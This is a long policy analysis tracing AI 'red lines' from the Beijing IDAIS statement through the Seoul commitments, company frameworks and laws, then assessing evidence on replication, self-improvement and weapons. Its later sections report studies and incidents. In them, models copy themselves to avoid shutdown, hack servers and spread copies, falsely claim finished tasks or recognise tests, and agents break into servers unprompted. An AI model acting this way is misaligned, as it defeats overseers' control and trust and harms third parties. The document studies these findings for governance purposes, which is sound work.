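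Numerical thresholds are less useful when the event is rare or has never happened. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for such catastrophes may yield only "a very broad plausible range". A company could therefore publish a precise limit on the yearly chance of an attack without being able to tell whether a model exceeded it.

Their work also shows that thresholds don't have to cover fewer dangers than prohibitions. Their first draft, from November 2024, defined intolerable risks only in terms of malicious use. After two workshops and other feedback, they widened the list to eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception, loss of human oversight, discrimination and economic disruption. The ministers at Seoul could have included cyberattacks too.

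Power-seeking is harder to include. Raman and colleagues do not list it separately, and neither does a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes how that framework sets both red lines and earlier warning indicators in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. A technical report then tested 18 models for signs that they had reached either. Since the framework sets red lines in these areas, its lack of a separate one for power-seeking suggests that power-seeking is difficult to test. The same difficulty may explain why the ministers left it out, although they may also have thought that their paragraph on human oversight covered enough of it.

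Seoul added little precision, because the ministers and companies did not agree on a single measurable limit. The companies did accept a duty to set some, which is more than the scientists could get from them, but measurement is just as difficult for a threshold as for a ban. Better tests would not settle where the limits belong, either. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, argues that placing red lines remains partly political even with verification, which would make it very important who places them.

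### What the scientists asked for after Seoul

The scientists met in Venice in September 2024, less than four months after the Seoul summit. In the statement from that meeting, IDAIS called the results of the two government summits "laudable" but wrote that states "must go further". The scientists kept the Beijing red lines and added thresholds that AI systems would reach before crossing them.

These "early-warning thresholds" are levels of capability at which a model might be crossing or approaching a red line. A model below them needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them has to submit a safety case, which the scientists describe as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. The scientists wrote that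 this would build on the companies' voluntary policies and align them with one another.

When a model reaches a threshold in the Venice plan, outsiders examine it, and there is still a prohibition beyond that threshold. Seoul's Company Commitments leave the examination to the company, and the only further limit is the company's promise to stop. The Venice plan was unfinished, however, since the scientists acknowledged that they still needed wider agreement on the risks and the red lines themselves.

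In 2023, before the Beijing list, the scientists wanted developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross red lines, according to CHAI. The Seoul commitments leave out this requirement for outside judgment, but the scientists repeated it in Venice and have never dropped it.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines". IDAIS describes these as limits on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI calls them "behavioral" red lines, a change from Beijing, where three of the five lines forbade abilities. The scientists may have had little choice, because the Shanghai statement warned that some existing systems already had both "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. A rule against using that ability could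 still help after it was too late to keep AI systems from gaining it.

A ban on conduct is easier for a developer to satisfy than a ban on abilities. This change moved the scientists closer to the ministers in Seoul, who had already considered propensities as well as abilities. But the scientists also made their demand tougher, because a red line that other countries can verify is much harder to ignore than one that a developer checks for itself.

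The London statement of April 2026 goes further towards thresholds and does not contain the phrase "red line". The scientists want governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for hacking ability. A model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment, and its release might be delayed, though not necessarily permanently. However, they want these rules fixed in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

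Their advice on biology departs even more clearly from Beijing. Until society has better defences, they would limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to "validated users", such as researchers at vetted institutions. On the strict reading of the Beijing weapons line, nobody should build a system with such capabilities. In London, the scientists accepted that these systems would exist and tried to control who could use them, which is a form of mitigation. They also recommended several tiers of oversight, similar to the safety levels for biological laboratories, so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone.

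The London statement doesn't withdraw the Beijing red lines. The statement is mainly about attacks by people, and the scientists describe its measures as necessary but not sufficient. Tsinghua University reports that they presented the cyber threat as a warning about later dangers, including loss of control. Different people attended each meeting, so the changes in wording may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

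Even with those reservations, it is difficult to argue after London that thresholds as such weakened the Beijing statement, since some of the same scientists now recommend them. They have consistently asked for legal requirements and for someone other than the developer to judge the evidence. The Seoul texts fall far short on both counts, so the demand lost much of its force. Governments could have avoided most of that loss, without returning to an outright ban, by making the thresholds compulsory and appointing someone to check them.

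### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A public campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society has tried to restore that force. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), published in September during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and all four founders of IDAIS.

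The campaign also won some support that the Beijing statement had lacked. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed as an organisation.

The organisers define red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances", but they want to build on the Seoul commitments rather than replace them. They suggest that governments turn the companies' promises into shared risk thresholds and then write these into national regulation and public purchasing rules. This would address the main weakness of the commitments, which is that each company chooses its own limits.

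The move to thresholds could also bring the companies' conditions into the red lines. The campaign's organisers say companies have started to put red lines into practice, citing an OpenAI rule to halt development above a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Development may resume once the safeguards are in place, so the rule isn't a red line by the campaign's own definition.

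The call does not say where the red lines should be. The organisers offer examples but endorse none, and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* objected that this leaves the hard part to governments. The objection is fair, although a longer list would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

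The Beijing wording is easily weakened, even by people campaigning for red lines. One of their examples would prohibit systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers attribute it to Chinese and American scientists, but the scientists' line covered any self-improvement and required human assistance as well as approval. The ministers in Seoul also dropped the requirement for assistance.

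By mid-2026, the organisers had spoken to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. They report that the same six concerns came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The first three overlap with the Beijing list, while the others go well beyond it.

The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. In their own account of progress, they mention a workshop during the summit but no endorsement. They proposed ending the year with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing countries to start treaty talks. Either would only begin negotiations, whereas the call that people signed was for a working agreement by then.

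As of 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments have not reached that agreement, though some have moved towards it. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pressed for common safety limits and independent verification in early September. Two weeks later, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards. These demands for outside judges and binding rules are much like those the scientists have been making since 2023.

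The United States is the main obstacle to binding international guardrails, although the campaign's organisers had counted Vice President Vance among the leaders who supported them. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

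At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent oversight. Even if governments meet his timetable, the framework will arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

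The organisers point out that smaller countries have made treaties without the great powers, as they did when they banned landmines in 1997. But a country that gives up landmines takes its own out of use, whatever other countries do. A treaty on AI without the United States would leave out the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. The treaty's members could still keep those companies' models out of their markets if the models crossed a red line, which is close to the penalty the scientists proposed in Beijing, but they could not stop the companies from building the models and using them in the United States.

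## Did governments and companies set the thresholds they promised?

Governments did not agree on any thresholds of severe risk. Their ministers had hoped to have a proposal ready by the Paris summit of February 2025, but they do not appear to have had one. The companies did better. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, and the best-known developers have thresholds for weapons and, in most cases, for cyberattacks and automated AI research. But those thresholds mattered because the companies had promised to stop if they could not make a model safe enough, and several of them have since weakened that promise.

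### What governments had ready for Paris

The ministers had planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, took up part of this work. It surveyed experts and consulted the public on thresholds, and held a session on them with Britain's AI Security Institute at the Paris summit. According to the OECD's blog post on the session, participants included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the research group SaferAI and the EU's AI Office.

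Aviation has the kind of threshold that AI lacks. The US regulator requires that the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely stay below one in a billion per flight hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few incidents to learn from. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. But that precedent isn't very encouraging, because HSE, the British safety regulator, didn't publish its guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk until 1988, more than thirty years after the country's first nuclear power station opened.

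The participants agreed more readily on which dangers need thresholds. Developers' frameworks already tended to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, AI systems that act autonomously, and cyberattacks, which the ministers in Seoul had left out. But some participants warned against groupthink and against demanding the same standard of evidence for every danger, since cybercrime is familiar, unlike runaway AI.

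The organisers ended with open questions, including how to respond when a model crosses a threshold. Ministers had left that question open in Seoul nine months earlier, and their officials were still asking for suggestions by email. Raman and colleagues at Berkeley had already drafted recommendations for intolerable-risk thresholds by November 2024, but no group of governments adopted them. The declaration that about sixty countries signed in Paris noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not mention thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

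American state lawmakers later wrote the closest thing to an official definition of severe risk. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by a campaigning nonprofit, lists the same definition for laws in New York and Illinois.

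HSE's limit for major industrial accidents also starts at about fifty deaths, and HSE considers the risk of such an accident intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. The state lawmakers set a rough threshold for severity but none for frequency, so each company decides how likely such an event may be.

### Which companies published a framework

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. A watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), graded the sixteen original signatories against that deadline in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It assessed the policies as written and, where it had evidence, how well the companies had carried them out. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had missed at least one part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report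 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, divides those ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short.

The grades are one group's opinion, but whether a company has published a framework at all is easy to check. METR, the testing organisation, keeps a public list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which in December 2025 stood as follows:

| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories (16) | Later signatories (4) |
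|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.ai |

Six of the original signatories therefore still had no framework for severe risks ten months after the deadline. They are probably the same six that fell short in February, in which case none of the companies that missed the deadline outright had caught up. The total does not seem to have changed since. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), presented in June 2026, also counted eight of the twenty signatories without a framework.

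All three Chinese signatories are among the eight. Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and France's Mistral still had no published framework. The failure is therefore not specific to China, as Zhang and colleagues also point out, but none of the three Chinese companies has yet published a framework.

Z.ai has failed to publish a framework, although its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has supported stronger measures. Zhang signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 and was the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Calling for governments to act requires little of a company, but a published framework would let outsiders compare Z.ai's conduct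 with its promises.

Most other Chinese developers never promised to set thresholds. Seventeen Chinese developers, including Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024, and much of the wording resembles that of the Seoul commitments. But according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the Seoul text is mainly about limits on frontier risks and what a company will do when it reaches a limit, whereas the Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure and on open-source models. Singer suggests that the Chinese government was relying on AI for economic growth and may have seen such limits as too restrictive.

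Singer also reports that the people who drafted the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Some may therefore have declined because of the thresholds, though they could have had other reasons, such as reluctance to sign a text that two foreign governments had organised.

The Chinese companies updated their commitments in July 2025, and five more joined. They now promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" more closely. A baseline could become a threshold, but the companies have not promised to stop if a model reaches it. Little of their testing is public. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the results.

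### What the frameworks contain

A published framework doesn't necessarily contain what the company promised. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against established practice in risk management. The median score was around 18%, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%. The researchers found many of the commitments so vague that an outsider could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

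METR recorded which elements each framework had in December 2025. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The companies had promised all three at Seoul. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. By this measure, six of the twenty signatories had written the central promise into a framework.

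The Seoul text let companies choose which risks to address, and Cohere chose malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, according to METR. Malware overlaps a little with the Beijing line on cyberattacks. But Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and does not cover weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, the ministers' two examples of severe risk.

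Even companies that worry about the same dangers disagree about which harms are severe. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls a harm catastrophic if it causes more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses the fifty-person standard in its legal compliance document, but its main policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for more extreme events, such as threats to human existence. Google DeepMind refers to severe harm without giving a figure. An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic for xAI but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe.

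Some companies have defined dangerous capabilities more exactly. OpenAI, for example, includes a baseline, which the Beijing line on weapons lacks. In the passages METR quotes, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Because the date is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise when a rival releases a better model.

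A model at the next level up, "Critical", could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carry out the whole production process by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and it must also do this while developing a Critical model.

The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever decides. OpenAI's first framework was more specific, allowing deployment only if a model's risk after mitigations was "medium" or lower. Now a group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership may reject its recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to overrule its safety advisers.

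xAI has the opposite problem. It gives numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risk and for loss of control, which makes it easy to tell whether a model has crossed one. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and regards the thresholds as effectively non-binding for that reason. A number that doesn't trigger an action is only a test score.

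### Company thresholds for the five Beijing dangers

The table below compares the frameworks of five leading developers in June 2026 with the Beijing red lines. It relies mainly on evidence the Future of Life Institute collected. "Partial" means the company covers the danger only within a broader category or at a lower level of concern.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Replication or self-improvement | Deception | Power-seeking |
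|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes: automated AI research | Partial: within sabotage and loss of control | No |
| OpenAI | Yes: biological and chemical | Yes | Yes: self-improvement | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes: speeding up or automating AI research | Partial: stealth, at a lower level | No |
| Meta | Yes: biological and chemical | Yes | Partial: within loss of control | Partial: within loss of control | No |
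| xAI | Yes: biological and chemical | No: tests without a threshold | No separate threshold | Partial: within loss of control | No |

All five companies have a threshold for weapons, though three leave out nuclear weapons, as the ministers did. Four have a threshold for cyberattacks, so the companies are closer to the Beijing scientists on this subject than the ministers were. The Beijing statement probably had little influence on this, because OpenAI's first framework predates it and companies that sell coding tools can see for themselves how good their models are getting at finding security flaws.

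Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for self-improvement, which the Ministerial Statement left out, and now watch for AI systems that could build their own successors. Replication, by contrast, has almost disappeared as a separate category. In METR's summary of the dangers covered by the twelve frameworks, the ministers' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" occurs only once, for the start-up Magic, which called its own thresholds illustrative. A model could be good at stealing computing power and hiding from its owners without being good at AI research, so a self-improvement threshold could miss it. This is true even if, as a company might argue, a model able to automate AI research could easily copy itself as well.

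Deception gets less attention. Google DeepMind has a threshold for stealth and "situational awareness", a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including whether people are testing it. It puts this threshold in a lower tier, for harm that is "significant but not severe", whereas the ministers in Seoul had given evasion of human oversight as an example of severe risk. OpenAI has no threshold for deception itself. Once a model becomes dangerous in some other way, the company requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

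No company has a threshold for power-seeking. Meta comes closest, having promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including that they accept being shut down and do not engage in "coercive power-seeking". It had not published the document by June 2026. The Beijing line on power also restricts conduct, so a rule for the model's behaviour is a sensible way to apply it. However, "coercive" is narrower than the scientists' "unduly" and would allow a system to gain influence by making people depend on it.

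The row for OpenAI may soon be out of date. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework after signs that its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards. The scientists asked for safety cases in Venice in 2024, but they also wanted independent experts to be able to approve them.

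### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, it cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone only loses ground to its rivals.

This is a serious argument, and much the same one led the Beijing scientists to ask for red lines that would apply to everybody. But they concluded that governments should bind all developers at once, while Anthropic concluded that it should not bind itself alone.

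The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the passages the Future of Life Institute quotes, the company recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Its own commitments are less ambitious. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For automated AI research, it promises several kinds of monitoring and testing, and published reports that outsiders can examine.

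Those reports are the policy's main replacement for the pause. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of its models' risks and explains why it decided to continue developing and deploying them. It may base that decision partly on how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent the public interest, must both approve the decision.

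According to Zhang and colleagues, METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. METR had helped Anthropic write the original policy, so the criticism came from a sympathetic organization, and as worded it applied to society as much as to the company. The director also feared a "frog-boiling effect". With a fixed threshold, everyone can see when a company has to stop, but with a series of reports, each a little more worrying than the last, there may never be such a moment.

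The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change, but still gave its framework a B-, the best grade of the nine companies. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have broken under pressure would have misled people about how safe they were. Outsiders also learn more from the reports than they would from a company that kept its promise to pause but published nothing about how close it was to pausing.

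The change is hard to reconcile with the fourth commitment Anthropic made in Seoul. The companies promised to stop if they could not keep the residual risk below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors did. If Anthropic had a model that created twice as much risk as its threshold allowed, and a rival had already released one just as dangerous, the Seoul commitment would require Anthropic to stop. But under its new policy, it could argue that its own model made little difference and carry on, with the approval of the board and the trust.

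Anthropic could reply in two ways. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", so a company could set its threshold as the amount of risk it adds to what competitors have already created. It would then comply even if the total risk were enormous, and if every company did this, none would ever have to stop. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly, and Anthropic did explain its change publicly. Both replies fit the wording, but they greatly weaken a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

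The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Some of these conditions date from February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. Google DeepMind's framework of that month said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised the same month to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as this was "commercially practicable". OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase and that its own safeguards remain stronger than the other company's. This is stricter than what Anthropic now allows itself, but the Seoul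 text contains no such exception.

The reviewers are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its worries. One of them, Stuart Russell, helped found the dialogues that produced the Beijing red lines. Mistral, which received the lowest overall score, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. But most of the evidence that companies have weakened their promises comes from the companies' own documents, not from the reviewers' opinions.

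The index's check on the Seoul commitments also left out the promise to stop, so a company can easily seem to comply. In that check, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had published its framework and, by the company's own account, put most of it into practice. In the reviewers' judgement, four of the six companies whose frameworks had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition in December 2025 have weakened their promises, either before or since then. The index did not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

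Anthropic also revises its policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more since February 2026. Frequent revisions are reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and the Seoul text allows for them. But they make a threshold less useful as a commitment, because the company can change it after seeing what its next model can do.

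### Thresholds in law

Some of the promises have become legal duties. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who don't follow it must show in another way that they meet the EU AI Act's binding requirements. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities and to follow their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, has nearly the same text, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Zhang and colleagues, all three cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the EU code also covers the harmful manipulation of people.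 Of the five Beijing subjects, weapons and cyberattacks are well covered, while replication and self-improvement are covered mainly under loss of control. Deception is covered separately in the American laws, which count a model deceiving its developer to get round controls as a critical safety incident if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. None of the three has a separate category for power-seeking.

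These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but the company still chooses most of what goes into it. Because it has to comply with whatever it publishes, it also has a reason to publish less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, one for the law and one for their wider safety policy. OpenAI (2026) said, when it published its legal document in May 2026, that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. Regulators will presumably hold the company to the legal document, so the more ambitious promises may stay voluntary.

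The legal documents are also limited in scope. Anthropic's applies mainly to models available outside the company, which has separate processes for internal use, some of them still in development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use in cases where a model might get round human oversight. This goes a little further than the ministers' plans in Seoul, which left out internal use.

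## Have AI systems reached the red lines or the thresholds, and what followed?

By December 2026, AI systems had crossed the Beijing line on power-seeking and very probably the one on cyberattacks. The main evidence is that in July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. Some open models can also copy themselves onto other computers without help, which crosses the replication line if one reads it literally. On weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2025 that they could no longer rule out the danger. Nobody has shown that an AI system can build its own successor alone or consistently mislead its makers.

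The companies' thresholds worked best for biological weapons, where they led to stronger safeguards before release. The thresholds had much less to do with the 2026 pauses in training.

### Replication

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first claim that AI had crossed one of the red lines. OpenAI and Google had reported that their best models could not replicate themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two weaker models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They put each model inside software that let it type commands into a computer, told it to create a running copy of itself on the same machine, and did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success only if the copy worked and didn't depend on the original. Meta's model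 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model.

The title claims more than the experiment shows. The researchers ordered the copying, so they had explicitly approved it. But the Beijing line requires a system to need human assistance as well as approval, so copying without assistance could still cross it, and nobody helped during the trials. The researchers had, however, helped a great deal beforehand by providing a computer powerful enough for two copies and starting the system in the folder that held its own files. A model that runs on a company's servers would normally have to steal its weights and then find somewhere to run them. If copying files already at hand is enough to cross the line, the line also rules out much ordinary open-source AI.

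*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, of which 11 succeeded. The researchers also gave some systems an unrelated task and let them find out that a human planned to shut them down. In some runs, the system then copied itself to another device without being told to. This is much closer to copying "without explicit human approval", but the researchers had built the situation to see whether it would happen, so the result is little evidence of how often systems would do this in ordinary use.

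Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested harder tasks in 2025 and so reached a calmer conclusion, that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but might soon. In their benchmark, *RepliBench*, models had to do things like open a cloud computing account, pass an identity check and get weights out of a protected server. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time still scores above 50%. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency but bad at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

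AISI tested the steps of replication separately, so its results are stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that fails an essential step can't replicate, but one that passes every step might still fail to carry them out in sequence. The scores may also understate what the models could do, because some models falsely reported finishing tasks they had not attempted, or stopped after identifying the test as a simulation.

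A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combined several of the steps. The agents had to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy working. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, managed 6%.

Those figures are less relevant to the Beijing line than they look, because Anthropic's models had no access to their own weights and copied an open model from Alibaba instead. The line covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", and the open model was presumably weaker than Opus 4.6. A small Alibaba model that copied itself in 33% of runs is better evidence. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.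 The servers had simple flaws and no defences, but the model gained access to them by itself, which the Fudan systems had not had to do. No human helped it after a single instruction at the start, so on a literal reading it crossed the line.

Copies also have to survive once people start looking for them. In early 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not make them very robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

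The evidence that systems copy themselves unprompted is mixed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of more than 20 AI agents, found that uncontrolled copying was common under realistic work pressures. But according to the law firm CMS, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had not yet seen evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two findings are compatible if they describe different behaviour. An agent that starts more copies of itself than it needs to get through its workload uses up computing resources, but it is far from escaping.

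None of this triggered a company threshold, because the two companies that had once treated replication as a trigger had stopped doing so by the time models could hack a server and copy themselves onto it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally required its stricter safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication, reduced this to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't hold up a release.

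### Self-improvement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Writing code doesn't amount to self-improvement if people decide what to build, so the share of research that an AI system leads is a better measure. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work.

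Because of this supervision, Claude was not improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". But the Beijing line is about what a system can do, and supervising a system doesn't show that it needs supervision. It is more reassuring that people still led almost three quarters of the work, and a system that can't do one essential step can't build a successor alone.

But the figure is rising quickly, and it could keep rising without anyone noticing that a model had crossed the line. Engineers may go on approving experiments while contributing less to each one, until their help makes no difference. To check, a company would have to withdraw its staff and see whether the system could carry on. Doing so at full scale would be what the scientists wanted to prevent, but a company could try it with a small model.

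Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research, but under its current policy, reaching it leads to monitoring and published reports rather than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei added one measure aimed directly at the problem. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The wait gives staff some time to learn what a model is like before it helps build the next one, but it is short and doesn't limit how much of the work the model may then take over.

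### Weapons of mass destruction

Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one of its tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. It added filters against dangerous biological and chemical requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

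OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" risk as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, says several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices in this way.

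Later evidence pointed the same way. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, and MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. But outperforming experts on a test doesn't show that a model can give someone the practical skill to make a pathogen. Anthropic's trial has a similar weakness, because it measured written plans, not laboratory work. It also dealt with acquiring a weapon, whereas the Beijing scientists used the word "design" in their red line.

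The public evidence does not establish that any model has "substantially" increased someone's ability to design a weapon of mass destruction, but it does show that two companies could not rule this out for their models. Under the Beijing plan, that doubt would have been enough to stop them. Instead, the companies improved their safeguards and released the models.

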